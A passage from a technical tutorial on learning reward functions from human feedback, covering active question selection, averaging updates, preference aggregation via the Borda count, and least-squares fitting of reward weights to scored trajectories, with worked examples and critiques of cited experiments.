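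Rahtz and colleagues later used a simpler mixture of traces with real people. They first collected feedback on 500 random traces, then on the 100 traces with the highest predicted reward and the 100 with the lowest. In the version of the arena with a cliff edge, the agent ate two of the three apples on average. Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and most of these falls were mistakes by the people exploring the arena.

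### Traces on which plausible rewards disagree

After a few answers, many weight vectors are still plausible. The program can represent them by a sample, either drawn from a probability distribution over weights or produced by training several networks from different random starts. A good question is one that these candidates would answer differently. The standard measure is the expected information gain, also called mutual information:

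I(Q) = H(y | Q) − E_w[H(y | Q, w)]

Here Q is the question, y is the answer, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer when the weights are unknown. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if they were known, because the user makes errors. With M sampled weight vectors, the estimate is

I(Q) ≈ (1/M) Σ_y Σ_w P(y | Q, w) log₂ [ M · P(y | Q, w) / Σ_w′ P(y | Q, w′) ]

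Without subtracting the second term, a program would choose the question with the most uncertain answer, even if that answer revealed nothing about the weights. Suppose that the mud weight is equally likely to be −0.3 or 0, and that the user follows the logistic rule with β = 6. If the user compares the dry route with the same route plus a wasted step, the answer is very uncertain, with an entropy of 0.98 bits, but the information gain is zero because the mud weight has no effect on either trace. Comparing the direct and dry routes gives a slightly lower entropy, 0.97 bits, but an information gain of 0.30 bits.

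An earlier criterion, volume removal, has a similar flaw. It favours questions whose possible answers are equally likely, so it often selects two nearly identical traces. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), whose software library *APReL* implements several of these criteria, describe information gain as a remedy that also produces questions people find easier to answer. They also explain that programs choose one question at a time because finding the best adaptive sequence of questions is NP-hard.

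Choosing questions in batches saves computing time, but the top ten questions are often near copies of one another. To avoid this, one method in the library starts with a larger set of good questions, finds the two most similar, drops the less informative one, and repeats until the batch is the right size.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared information gain with two simpler criteria, the entropy of the answer and disagreement among the sampled models. The experiments used five ways of representing uncertainty in a neural network and gave each 60 simulated comparisons per task. Only information gain matched or beat choosing questions at random for all five. However, policies trained on the resulting rewards performed about equally well, even though some reward models predicted the user's answers better than others.

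### Traces chosen to improve the final policy

A question can be informative about the weights and still make no difference to what the robot does. The expected utility of selection instead measures how good the user's preferred option will be. If x is the new trace and b is the best one so far, then

EUS(x) = E_w[ max(w·μ(x), w·μ(b)) ]

where μ of a trace is its discounted feature total. The formula assumes that the user picks the better trace without error. Subtracting the expected value of the option that the program would choose without asking gives the expected benefit of the question.

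| Possible mud weights | Question | Entropy of answer | Information gain | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 or 0 | Direct or dry | 0.97 bits | 0.30 bits | 0.07 |
| −0.3 or 0 | Dry or one wasted step | 0.98 bits | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 or −5 | Direct or dry | 0.28 bits | 0.05 bits | 0 |

In the last row, the answer gives a little information about the mud weight, but the dry route is best with either weight. A different question would be more useful to someone who only needs a policy for this field.

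Averaging over all plausible weights takes a lot of computation when there are many features. In *APRIL*, Akrour and colleagues instead fit two weight vectors, one for the case where the user prefers the new trace and one for the opposite case. They weight each case by how easily it fits the earlier answers. In an artificial test with 10 to 100 dimensions, this came close to an estimate based on 10,000 sampled weight vectors. The gap between this method and random selection closed as the number of dimensions grew.

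Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, combine information gain with a focus on the policy. Their method, IDRL, samples plausible rewards and computes a policy for each. It then makes two choices, where G(π) is the uncertain value of a policy:

1. π₁, π₂ = the pair of policies with the largest H(G(π) − G(π′))
2. Q = the question with the largest I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); y)

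For example, if both policies pick up a cherry and neither picks up a pear, IDRL doesn't query the reward of either fruit, because those rewards cannot affect the choice between the policies.

They tested IDRL on simulated robots that must move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The table gives the regret after 20 questions.

| Method | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
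| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, policies updated 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions by information gain about the reward did worse than choosing them at random here, because it selected questions about parts of the corridor that didn't affect the policy. IDRL did better but needed much more time for planning. With frequent updates it took about 40 hours, even though each update started from the previous policies, while the other methods took 2 to 3 hours. Its advantage was also less consistent on standard walking and running tasks with neural network rewards, where it did better on average but worse than random questions on a few tasks.

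Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the developer specify what the learned reward has to get right. The developer supplies a function f(w, w′) that is high when two rewards are equivalent for the purpose at hand. The program then picks the question after which two plausible rewards, drawn at random, are expected to agree best:

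maximise over Q: Σ_y E_{w,w′}[ P(y | Q, w) P(y | Q, w′) f(w, w′) ] / E_w[ P(y | Q, w) ]

All the averages use the weights that are plausible before the question is asked, so the program doesn't need to draw a new sample for every possible answer. The function f might compare how two rewards rank a set of traces, or how well each predicts the answers that the other implies. With one choice of f, the formula reduces to ordinary information gain.

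Ellis and colleagues tested how well rewards learned with the method transferred between two sets of artificial traces, from one robot arm to another in a feeding task, and from comments on a veterinary forum to comments on a philosophy forum. The method beat information gain about the weights in all three tests. They simulated the users and measured agreement between rewards, not the regret of a trained policy.

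For transfer, the choice of environment can matter as much as the choice of trace. For example, comparing the direct and dry routes can distinguish mud weights of −0.1 and −5 only in the flooded version of the field. *CRED* (2026) includes the environment in its search for questions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to transition dynamics. It first cycles through the available dynamics, then queries those with the largest estimated information gain.

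### Why an exact target can be hard to hit

A developer might want to specify a trace's features directly, for example to show the user a lot of mud and nothing else unusual. Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016), in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, prove that finding a policy whose feature expectations equal a given target is strongly NP-hard. Their proof translates 3-SAT into this problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x or not-y or z", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. The translated MDP has one feature per variable and works as follows:

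1. The run starts by moving to a random clause.
2. The policy picks one of the clause's three variables. This adds −1 to the variable's feature, or +1 if the clause negates the variable.
3. The run moves to a state that belongs to this variable and is shared by all clauses. The policy adds +1 to the same feature for "true" or −1 for "false", and the run ends.

The target is zero for every feature. Suppose the policy chooses "true" for x. Each clause whose chosen literal is x contributes −1 + 1 = 0, while each clause whose chosen literal is not-x contributes 2. Nothing can cancel the 2, because the policy makes the same choice in x's state every time. The same argument works for "false", so the policy meets the target only if every clause's chosen literal is true, in which case the variable choices satisfy the formula.

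This argument works only if the policy is deterministic, although the paper's definition of a policy allows random choices. If one clause picks x and another picks not-x, a policy that chooses with equal probability in x's state averages zero without satisfying both clauses. Linear programming can find a randomised policy with given feature expectations in polynomial time, if one exists. But such a policy meets the target only on average, and the traces the user sees may all miss it.

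NP-hardness means that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. "Strongly" means that this holds even when all the numbers in the problem are small. Strong NP-hardness does not imply that the problem takes exponential time or that typical cases are hard. In practice, most methods avoid exact targets and choose the best question from a pool of traces they already have.

### Choosing questions while training a language model

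*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, published in March 2026, applies this pool approach to language models. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and a complete response is a trace. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses. A reward model with 100 small output networks predicts, for each pair, how likely the simulated judge is to prefer one response to the other. The program sends the judge the pair for which these predictions vary most:

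maximise over Y, Y′: Var_z[ P_z(Y over Y′) ]

where z runs over the 100 networks. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral". The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which would have taught the learner almost nothing.

After every 64 prompts, the program updates both the reward model and the language model, then continues from the updated models. This is the extreme case of restarting from the previous round, since the program never solves for an optimal policy. Earlier versions of this kind of training improved for a while and then collapsed. The researchers prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every response.

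The paper compared four procedures on up to 200,000 training prompts, measuring how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on 1,000 new prompts. The standard procedure collected all of its responses from the original model and trained afterwards. The full method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the standard procedure's result with 200,000. The paper also projects a thousandfold saving at one million choices, but this figure comes from extending fitted curves well beyond the data.

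The tenfold saving reflects both the choice of questions and the continual updates, which the standard procedure lacked. A fairer test of the questions compares the full method with a version that updated continually but picked two of the 16 responses at random. That version clearly beat the standard procedure, but the full method did better still. The same simulated judge supplied the training choices and scored the final responses, so the experiment measures how quickly the model learned to satisfy that judge. The saving with human judges could be different.

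## Updating the reward by averaging

Once the user has answered, the program has to turn the feedback into a new reward function. The simplest way is to average, but "averaging" can mean four different calculations:

- a running mean of all the feedback on each state;
- a moving average, in which old feedback gradually loses its weight;
- the mean of the reward weights from several rounds;
- the mean over several users.

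### A running mean for each state

Suppose the user gives a number for single cells of the field. The program stores an estimate R and a count n for each cell. When new feedback f arrives, it adds 1 to n and applies

R ← R + (f − R) / n

The result is the mean of all the answers so far, and the program doesn't have to store them. The first answer replaces the starting guess. A developer who has some confidence in the guess can start the count at 5, which gives the guess as much weight as five answers.

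If each answer is the hidden reward plus an independent error with standard deviation σ, the mean of n answers has a standard error of σ/√n, so halving the standard error takes four times as many answers. With σ = 0.2, the standard error is 0.1 after 4 answers and 0.02 after 100.

The mean converges on the user's average answer, which may differ from the hidden reward. More answers do not remove the bias at the ends of a scale, or the error from a user confusing a cell's reward with the value of what comes after it.

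### A constant step size

A running mean adapts slowly if the user's preferences change. Suppose the mean for a muddy cell is −0.3 after 100 answers. The robot then gets better tyres and the user stops minding mud, so the new reward is 0. It takes 900 more answers to bring the mean within 0.03 of that.

The alternative is to replace 1/n with a constant step size α:

R ← R + α(f − R)

Each new answer gets weight α, and the weights of all earlier answers are multiplied by 1 − α. With α = 0.1, the estimate comes within 0.03 of the new reward after 22 answers.

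Faster adaptation makes the estimate noisier. If v is its long-run variance, one update turns v into (1 − α)²v + α²σ². Setting this equal to v gives

v = ασ² / (2 − α)

With α = 0.1, the variance is σ²/19, so the estimate is only as precise as a mean of 19 answers, no matter how many the user gives.

| Step size α | As precise as a mean of | Answers needed to correct 90% of a change |
|---|---|---|
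| 0.5 | 3 answers | 4 |
| 0.1 | 19 answers | 22 |
| 0.02 | 99 answers | 114 |

The same calculation is standard in factory quality control. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, a set of university course notes, also gives the variance after n answers, which is v multiplied by 1 − (1 − α)²ⁿ. Early estimates look precise only because they are still close to the starting guess. If the guess for mud is −0.05 and the hidden reward is −0.3, the estimate after ten answers with α = 0.1 is still −0.21 on average. Using the step size α / (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) avoids this problem because it starts at 1, which discards the guess, and then falls towards α.

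If the simulated user's hidden reward never changes, the running mean is the better choice. A constant step size makes sense when preferences drift.

### Sharing a trace's score among its states

Users often score whole traces, so the program has to divide each score among the states in the trace. The simplest rule is to divide it equally and then average each state's shares across traces.

Suppose a run visits a or b, then c or d. The hidden rewards are a = 1, b = 2, c = 4 and d = 0, without discounting. The user scores four traces without error:

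| Trace | Score | Share per state |
|---|---|---|
| a, c | 5 | 2.5 |
| a, c | 5 | 2.5 |
| b, d | 2 | 1 |
| b, c | 6 | 3 |

The averages are a = 2.5, b = (1 + 3)/2 = 2, c = (2.5 + 2.5 + 3)/3 = 2.67 and d = 1. The best policy for this learned reward visits a and c, which is worth 5. Visiting b and c would be worth 6, so the regret is 1.

State a looks better than b because of the states that came with it. In this example, a state's average is half its own reward plus half the mean reward of the states that came with it. State a always came with c, so its average is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. State b came with d half of the time, so its average is (2 + 2)/2 = 2.

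More rounds don't help if the program only shows traces from the current best policy. Every new trace is (a, c), every new share is 2.5, and the estimate for b never changes. The loop has settled on the wrong policy even though the feedback has no noise. A single trace of (a, d), which scores 1, would correct the mistake by lowering the estimate for a to 1.83. Least squares, which the next section covers, finds the correct policy from the original four scores.

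Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, use almost the same method for tasks where the reward arrives only at the end of a run. They rescale the scores to between 0 and 1, then set the reward of each state-action pair to the mean score of all traces that contain it. In simulated walking tasks, their agents learned faster than agents using three other methods, including one that fits a neural network to the scores. They leave convergence to future work.

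Exploration probably explains much of the difference from the four-trace example. If the agent in that example makes a tenth of its choices at random, c follows a and b equally often, and the averages approach 2.4 for a and 2.9 for b. In one experiment, on a grid of 2,500 cells, Gangwani and colleagues started with half of the actions random and ran 15,000 episodes, which a simulated user can score but a person cannot.

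Equal sharing causes a different problem when runs vary in length. In the field, the direct route scores 0.22 over three steps and the dry route 0.59 over five. The averages are 0.07 for the muddy cells, 0.12 for the dry cells and 0.10 for the depot. Every cell now has a positive reward, so the robot does best by never finishing. Under the learned reward, moving back and forth between dry cells forever is worth 1.06, compared with 0.42 for taking the dry route to the depot.

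El Asri and colleagues avoid this in one of their two methods by treating the averages as values instead of rewards. They estimate the value V(s) of a dialogue state from the scores of the dialogues that passed through it, and use the shaping term γV(s′) − V(s) as the reward for moving from s to s′. A policy then gains nothing by cycling through the same states, but a dialogue's predicted score depends only on its last state. In a test on 200 dialogues with ratings from −1 to 1, the predictions were off by 0.31 on average, against 0.29 for regression. They did not train a policy on either reward, so the regret is unknown.

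### Averaging weights across rounds

When feedback is noisy, the learned weights can jump around from one round to the next, and a developer may want to average them. This is safe if the weights from all the rounds have an optimal policy in common. A policy π is optimal for weights w if

w·μ(π) ≥ w·μ(π′) for every policy π′

If this holds for w₁ and w₂, adding the inequalities shows that it holds for w₁ + w₂. It also holds when w is multiplied by any positive number. The weights that make π optimal therefore form a convex cone, a set that contains all averages and positive multiples of its members. For example, the robot takes the dry route when the mud weight is −0.1 or −5, so it also takes that route when the weight is their average, −2.55.

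The guarantee fails when the weights lead to different policies. Suppose the robot can go to one of three goals. One round gives the goals rewards of (1, 0.6, 0), and another gives (0, 0.6, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.6, 0.5), so the robot goes to the second goal, which is not the best choice under either reward. Mixing the two policies, which a later section covers, would send it only to the first or third goal.

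Whether the middle goal is a mistake depends on what the two rewards represent. If they are equally likely candidates for one user's hidden reward, the middle goal is the best choice, because it is worth 0.6 under either one, while the other goals are worth only 0.5 on average. But weights from early rounds are usually less credible because they are based on less feedback, so averaging all rounds equally brings back old mistakes.

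Averaging rewards that agree on one action can produce a reward that favours a different action. Atrash and Pineau (2009), in *A Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Approach for Customizing Human-Robot Interfaces*, kept 20 candidate rewards for a robotic wheelchair and asked a simulated user with a known reward for the best action at each step. The program then moved its average reward towards the candidates whose policies agreed with the answer. The policies came to match the user's choices more often, but candidates that agree on one action can disagree about later ones. Suppose that turning left leads to a fork with the two outer goals, while turning right leads to the middle goal. Both of the rewards above favour turning left, but their average favours turning right.

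The program also needs to put the weights on a common scale before averaging them. Suppose one round gives mud and depot weights of −0.3 and 1, and another gives −0.5 and 10. The first pair favours the dry route and the second the direct one. Their plain average is −0.4 and 5.5, which favours the direct route, mostly because the second pair has larger numbers. Dividing each pair by its depot weight first gives mud weights of −0.3 and −0.05. These average to −0.175, which favours the dry route.

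Adding a constant to every reward can change the optimal policy, unlike dividing by a positive number, as the earlier example of a bonus for every step showed. Atrash and Pineau put all rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, on the grounds that a linear transformation leaves the policy unchanged, but this doesn't hold for tasks that end when the robot reaches a goal. Shifting and scaling the field's hidden rewards this way gives mud 0, plain ground 0.23 and the depot 1. Wandering on plain ground forever is then worth 2.08, more than the dry route's 1.30.

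### Averaging scores across users

If several users score the same states, the mean of their scores estimates the average reward across those users. A policy optimal for this average gives the users the most value in total, though it may not be the best for any one of them. If the rewards (1, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 1) belong to two people, the middle goal gives each of them 0.6, a reasonable compromise. Either outer goal would give one person 1 and the other 0.

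The total is only meaningful if the users' scales are comparable. Someone who reports −3 for mud has ten times the influence of someone who reports −0.3, even if both dislike it equally. Rescaling every user's scores to the same range removes this advantage, but also hides real differences in how much people care.

The standard error also has to account for repeated answers from the same user. If ten users each score a cell ten times, the 100 answers are not independent samples of what users in general want. They give a precise estimate of those ten people's preferences, but the average of ten people can still be far from the average of everyone who will use the robot.

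### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

Comparisons from several users don't produce the mean reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when a program pools comparisons from people who disagree and fits a single reward with the logistic rule. They proved that the learned reward ranks the options by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. Here, an option's Borda count is the average probability that a random user prefers it to a random option:

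Borda(A) = average over B of P(A over B)

Comparing an option with itself counts as a tie, or 0.5.

The proof is short. At the best fit, the average win rate that the learned reward predicts for each option equals the average win rate in the data:

average over B of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))) = Borda(A)

The left side increases with r_A, so a higher Borda count always means a higher learned reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this equation to Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who assumed that the logistic rule generated the data. The 2023 paper's contribution was to apply the equation to users with different preferences and work out the consequences.

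One of its examples has three options. Option X is worth 10 for 60% of users and 0 for the rest. Option Y is worth 3 for 90% of users and 1 for the rest, and option Z is worth 2 for everyone.

| Option | Mean reward | Wins against the other options | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 60% against Y, 60% against Z | 0.57 |
| Y | 2.8 | 40% against X, 90% against Z | 0.60 |
| Z | 2 | 40% against X, 10% against Y | 0.33 |

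X has by far the highest mean reward and beats each of the other options with a majority of users, but the learned reward is highest for Y because the Borda count averages each option's rank within a user's preferences, not its reward. X ranks last for 40% of users, and the 60% who love it cannot show how strongly they prefer it by picking it over Y.

The result also depends on which options the program shows. Y comes first if Z makes up a third of the options in the comparisons, as in the table, but X comes first if Z makes up less than a quarter, even though users' preferences are the same. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem with language models, which often produce many near-copies of one answer, and the number of copies can change the learned reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise concludes that pooling comparisons does not recover a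 neutral "human preference".

Users can exploit this. Suppose 11 users in every 100 prefer X to Y and Y to Z, but falsely report that they prefer Z to Y. Y's win rate against Z falls from 90% to 79%, which is enough to put X first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking and the mean agree if the users' deviations from the mean are independent and have the same distribution for every option, apart from some unusual distributions. In general, though, comparisons don't contain enough information to find the mean. Suppose option A is worth 0 to everyone. If B is worth 3 to half of the users and −1 to the rest, its mean is 1. If B is instead worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, its mean is −1. Users split evenly between A and B in both cases, so the comparison data are identical.

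The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable reward for every option. A linear reward w·φ has fewer adjustable weights than there are traces, so its ranking can differ from both the Borda count and the mean.

Feedback can also conflict because people were given different instructions for judging responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons of chatbot responses, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They tested it on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model preferred the harmful response to the safe one for 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons.

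To address this, they predict a range of possible rewards for each response, and disagreement widens the range. Ranking responses by the low end of the range cut the 25% to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

Other methods change how the program combines users' feedback. Halpern and colleagues note that many deployed systems take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward. With enough data, this ranks options by the number of pairs they win, so X would come first in the table. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that learns a small set of reward functions for the whole group and a separate list of weights for each user, rather than a single average. A new user then needs to make only a few comparisons, because the program has only a few weights to fit.

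A developer can study disagreement between users by simulating users with different hidden rewards. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) uses 60 simulated raters in three equal groups. One group prefers responses of 20 to 35 words, another prefers 60 to 90 words, and the third prefers technical responses of 40 to 60 words. The developer can then measure regret separately for each group, since an average over all 60 raters could hide high regret in one group.

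### When averaging is enough

A running mean works well when users judge single states, every important state gets enough answers, and the users broadly agree. Ranking two states correctly about 98% of the time takes roughly 8σ²/Δ² answers per state, where Δ is the difference between their rewards. With σ = 0.2 and Δ = 0.1, that is 32 answers per state, or 3,200 for a field of 100 cells.

Averaging over all cells of the same type takes far fewer answers, provided each cell has only one relevant feature. If most muddy cells are also steep, the average for mud includes the user's dislike of slopes. This is the same problem that made a look better than b.

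When the user scores whole traces, averaging works only if each state appears with a similar mix of other states. If the user scores all four possible traces in the example once, the averages are a = 1.5, b = 2, c = 2.75 and d = 0.75. The differences are half as large as they should be, but the policy is correct. A loop that shows the user only traces from its best policy soon loses this balance, so averaging works better on traces the developer collects in advance or with plenty of random actions.

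With a simulated user, the developer can easily check whether averaging is causing errors by turning off the noise and running the loop with an exact planner. If the regret levels off above zero, more feedback on the same kinds of traces will not help. The program then needs different traces, or an update that estimates the rewards of all the states together.

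## Fitting the reward to scored traces

Averaging led to the wrong policy in the four-trace example because it estimated each state's reward separately. Least squares estimates all the rewards together, so it can separate a state's own contribution to a score from that of the other states in the same trace.

### Least squares on feature totals

Suppose the hidden reward is linear, and the user's score v for a trace h is its discounted total reward plus an error η:

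v = Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) + η = w·μ(h) + η

The program can compute the trace's discounted feature total, μ(h), from the recording. Only the weights are unknown, and every scored trace gives one equation for them. Because of the errors, there are usually no weights that satisfy all the equations, so the program takes the ones with the smallest total squared error:

ŵ = argmin over w of Σᵢ (vᵢ − w·μ(hᵢ))² = (MᵀM)⁻¹ Mᵀv

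The matrix M has one row of feature totals per trace, and v is now the list of scores. *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (El Asri, Geist and colleagues, 2016) studies this estimator under the name Score-based IRL, and Burchfiel and colleagues (2016) study it as Distance Minimization IRL. The traces can come from any policy, good or bad, so a user can score old logs. The regression doesn't need the transition probabilities, which only the planner uses once the weights are known.

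In the field example, an error-free user scores the direct route at 0.22 and the dry route at 0.59, which gives two equations:

1.71 · mud + 0.73 · depot = 0.22
0.59 · depot = 0.59

The solution is the hidden reward, −0.3 for mud and 1 for the depot. If the user scores from 1 to 10 with the bins described earlier, the routes get a 7 and a 10. The program can convert these to the midpoints of their bins, 0.18 and 0.54. The weights are then −0.28 and 0.91, and the robot still takes the dry route.

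Fitting the weights to the raw scores would be a mistake. A run that stays on plain ground and never reaches the depot has feature totals of zero, so the model predicts a score of 0 whatever the weights are, but the user gives it a 6. If the score for zero reward is unknown, the program can add a constant to the formula and estimate it along with the weights.

### Too few independent traces

The formula works only if MᵀM is invertible, which requires at least as many linearly independent traces as there are features. Traces are linearly independent if no trace's feature totals are a weighted sum of the others'. For example, a hundred scores for the dry route would help estimate the depot's weight but couldn't be used to estimate the weight for mud.

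The four traces from the previous section, two of them identical, give three equations for four unknown rewards:

a + c = 5
b + d = 2
b + c = 6

The only other possible trace, (a, d), would not help, because its score of 5 + 2 − 6 = 1 already follows from the others. Every run visits either a or b, then either c or d, so adding any amount to the rewards of a and b and subtracting it from those of c and d leaves all the scores unchanged.

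A common choice is the smallest-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared rewards. Here it is a = 1.25, b = 2.25, c = 3.75 and d = −0.25. All four rewards differ from the hidden values of 1, 2, 4 and 0. But b is worth 1 more than a, and c is worth 4 more than d, as in the hidden rewards, so the best policy visits b and c and has zero regret. Every other exact solution has the same two differences and therefore also gives zero regret.

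Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of squared weights, which changes the formula to

ŵ = (MᵀM + λI)⁻¹ Mᵀv

The matrix is now always invertible, and as λ approaches zero, the result approaches the smallest-norm solution. LASSO instead penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. This sets many weights to exactly zero, so it suits problems where only a few of many features matter. In the example, LASSO with a tiny penalty can return any exact solution with c between 4 and 5, including the hidden reward.

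The leftover ambiguity can matter in a new task. The rewards a = 4, b = 5, c = 1 and d = −3 also fit every score. If the robot could visit only one of the four states, it would choose b under these rewards, although c is worth twice as much to the user.

Least squares also needs varied traces. If the user scores only (a, c), the smallest-norm solution is a = c = 2.5 and b = d = 0, and the loop stays on the wrong policy, as it did with averaging. Adding the score for (b, d) raises b and d to 1, which is not enough to change the policy. The program finds the best policy only after the user has scored (b, c) or (a, d).

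### Bounds on the regret

Burchfiel and colleagues bound the regret using the user's largest scoring error, δ, and the largest gap between a score and the fitted reward's prediction, ε:

regret ≤ 2(δ + ε)

The bound holds if the feature expectations of both the learned policy and the best policy under the hidden reward are weighted averages of the traces' feature totals (that is, lie in their convex hull). The learned and hidden rewards differ by at most δ + ε on every scored trace, and therefore on any weighted average of the traces. At worst, the learned reward overestimates the value of the learned policy by δ + ε and underestimates that of the best policy by the same amount.

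In the field example with ten bins, δ is half a bin, or 0.06, and ε is zero because two weights can fit two scores exactly. The regret is therefore at most 0.12. The direct route would have a regret of 0.37, so the learned reward has to favour the dry route.

The convex-hull condition is hard to meet. If the MDP is deterministic and every run starts in the same state, no complete trace has a higher return than the best policy, so the best policy can be an average of scored traces only if the user has already scored an optimal trace. With a human user, the developer also can't check whether the best policy meets the condition, because finding that policy requires knowing the hidden reward.

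El Asri and colleagues prove a different kind of bound, which improves as the user scores more traces. They assume that the traces are independent samples and that the scoring error averages zero for every trace. With high probability, and leaving out smaller terms,

average squared regret ≤ [2(C* + Ĉ) / (1 − γ)²] · [λ_M / λ_m] · [σ²d / n]

The average is over starting states. The terms are:

- σ²d / n, the variance of the scoring error times the number of features d, divided by the number of traces n;
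- λ_m, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of μ(h)μ(h)ᵀ, which is close to zero if some weighted sum of the feature totals, with weights whose squares add up to 1, is itself close to zero on almost every trace;
- λ_M, the largest eigenvalue of the corresponding average for the features of single states;
- C* and Ĉ, which measure how much more often the best and learned policies visit certain states than the reference distribution does;
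- 1 / (1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ = 0.9.

The bound is on the squared regret, so halving the regret it allows takes four times as many traces. If the scoring error is five times as large, the same guarantee takes 25 times as many traces. El Asri and colleagues acknowledge that C* and Ĉ are very hard to estimate, so the bound can't predict the regret in a particular task. It can also be far too pessimistic. In the four-trace example, λ_m is zero and the theorem doesn't apply, yet the regret is zero.

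### Tests on random MDPs

El Asri and colleagues tested the method on 50 randomly generated MDPs, each with 100 states, 5 actions and 10 possible next states per action. Every state had its own feature and a hidden reward between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, totals fell between 0 and 10. The simulated user's scores included the rounding error and Gaussian noise (σ = 1) described earlier. Rounding adds a variance of only 1/12, so most of the error came from the Gaussian noise.

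A random policy generated the traces, which averaged about 100 steps. As the number of traces rose from 100 to 1,000, the loss in value fell towards zero. The program learned good policies without expert demonstrations, though scoring even 100 traces is a lot of work for one person.

Next, they fixed the number of traces at 500 and raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 5, half the maximum score. The policies performed well at low noise, but as the noise increased they got steadily worse and the results varied more from run to run. They conclude that noise is "not too influential", which understates this trend.

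They also tested when scores are worth collecting. They generated traces with an expert that acted optimally in some states and randomly in the rest, then gave the same traces to Score-based IRL and two ordinary IRL methods. The ordinary methods were Projection, which is Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, and SCIRL, which treats the problem as classifying the expert's actions. Only Score-based IRL received scores. The table shows the approximate share of states in which the expert had to act optimally for each ordinary method to match Score-based IRL.

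| Traces | Projection | SCIRL |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60% | 40% |
| 500 | 80% | 55% |

Scoring was unnecessary when the demonstrations exceeded these quality thresholds. The thresholds rose with the number of traces, so scores help most with a large collection of mediocre traces.

### Terrain in a satellite image

Burchfiel and colleagues divided a satellite image into a 45 × 30 grid of 1,350 states and labelled each by hand with a reward. Road was worth 10, grass 1, dirt 0, shrubs −5 and trees −10. A simulated user scored traces by adding up these rewards, and the learner received only features computed from the image.

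They report the learned policy's value as a fraction of the best policy's, after shifting all the rewards so that the lowest is zero. The shift makes the results look better. The reward for road becomes 20 and for dirt 10, so a robot that wandered on dirt forever would score half as much as one that stayed on the road.

The learned policy averaged more than 0.8 with five features (one per terrain type) and 30 random traces, even when the user had only five possible scores. In another test, the program changed each score by a random amount of up to 100% of its value, and the learned policy reached almost 0.8 after only nine traces. This noise is proportional to the score, so traces with totals near zero got almost exact scores. A user who is equally unsure about every trace would be harder to learn from.

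The experiments also used about 63,000 general-purpose image features, such as colour histograms and the outputs of edge and texture filters, because a developer may not know which features matter. With 30 error-free scores, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data, but LASSO found one whose policy reached more than 0.88. Performance remained good when errors were at most 12.5% of each score, but declined noticeably with larger errors.

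The last test applied the learned reward to new terrain. Three demonstrators with different movement rules crossed the left half of the image. One got permanently stuck among trees, another escaped with probability 0.5 at each attempt, and the third moved in a random direction half of the time. All three chose the wrong action a quarter of the time. The learner, which could move freely, then had to cross the right half. It performed well after a reasonable number of traces, without access to the demonstrators' movement rules. This is an advantage over ordinary IRL, which generally needs those rules to distinguish a demonstrator's preferences from its limitations.

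### Scored dialogues

El Asri and colleagues also applied their method to a telephone system that negotiates appointments. Using 1,734 real conversations that users had rated from 1 to 10, they fitted a model that predicts the rating from the number of turns, the speech recogniser's failures and confidence, and task completion, which measures how well the chosen slot suits both sides. They used this model to score simulated dialogues, learned a reward function from the scores, and trained a policy on that reward.

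| Policy | Predicted rating | Turns | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 8.27 | 6.5 | 0.88 |
| Learned from 500 dialogues | 8.37 | 5.6 | 0.80 |
| Learned from 1,000 dialogues | 8.42 | 4.9 | 0.79 |
| Learned from 1,500 dialogues | 8.45 | 4.8 | 0.79 |

The learned policy gained 0.18 points by making conversations shorter, but task completion dropped by 10%. If the rating model is accurate, users would accept a less convenient slot to end the call sooner. But the same model produced both the training scores and the evaluation scores, and no real user tried the new policy.

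### Regression inside the loop

In both 2016 papers, the user scores a fixed collection of traces. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) instead collect a new trace after each fit. In each round, their program fits the rewards by ridge regression, computes a policy, runs it once and observes the total reward, which it uses in the next fit.

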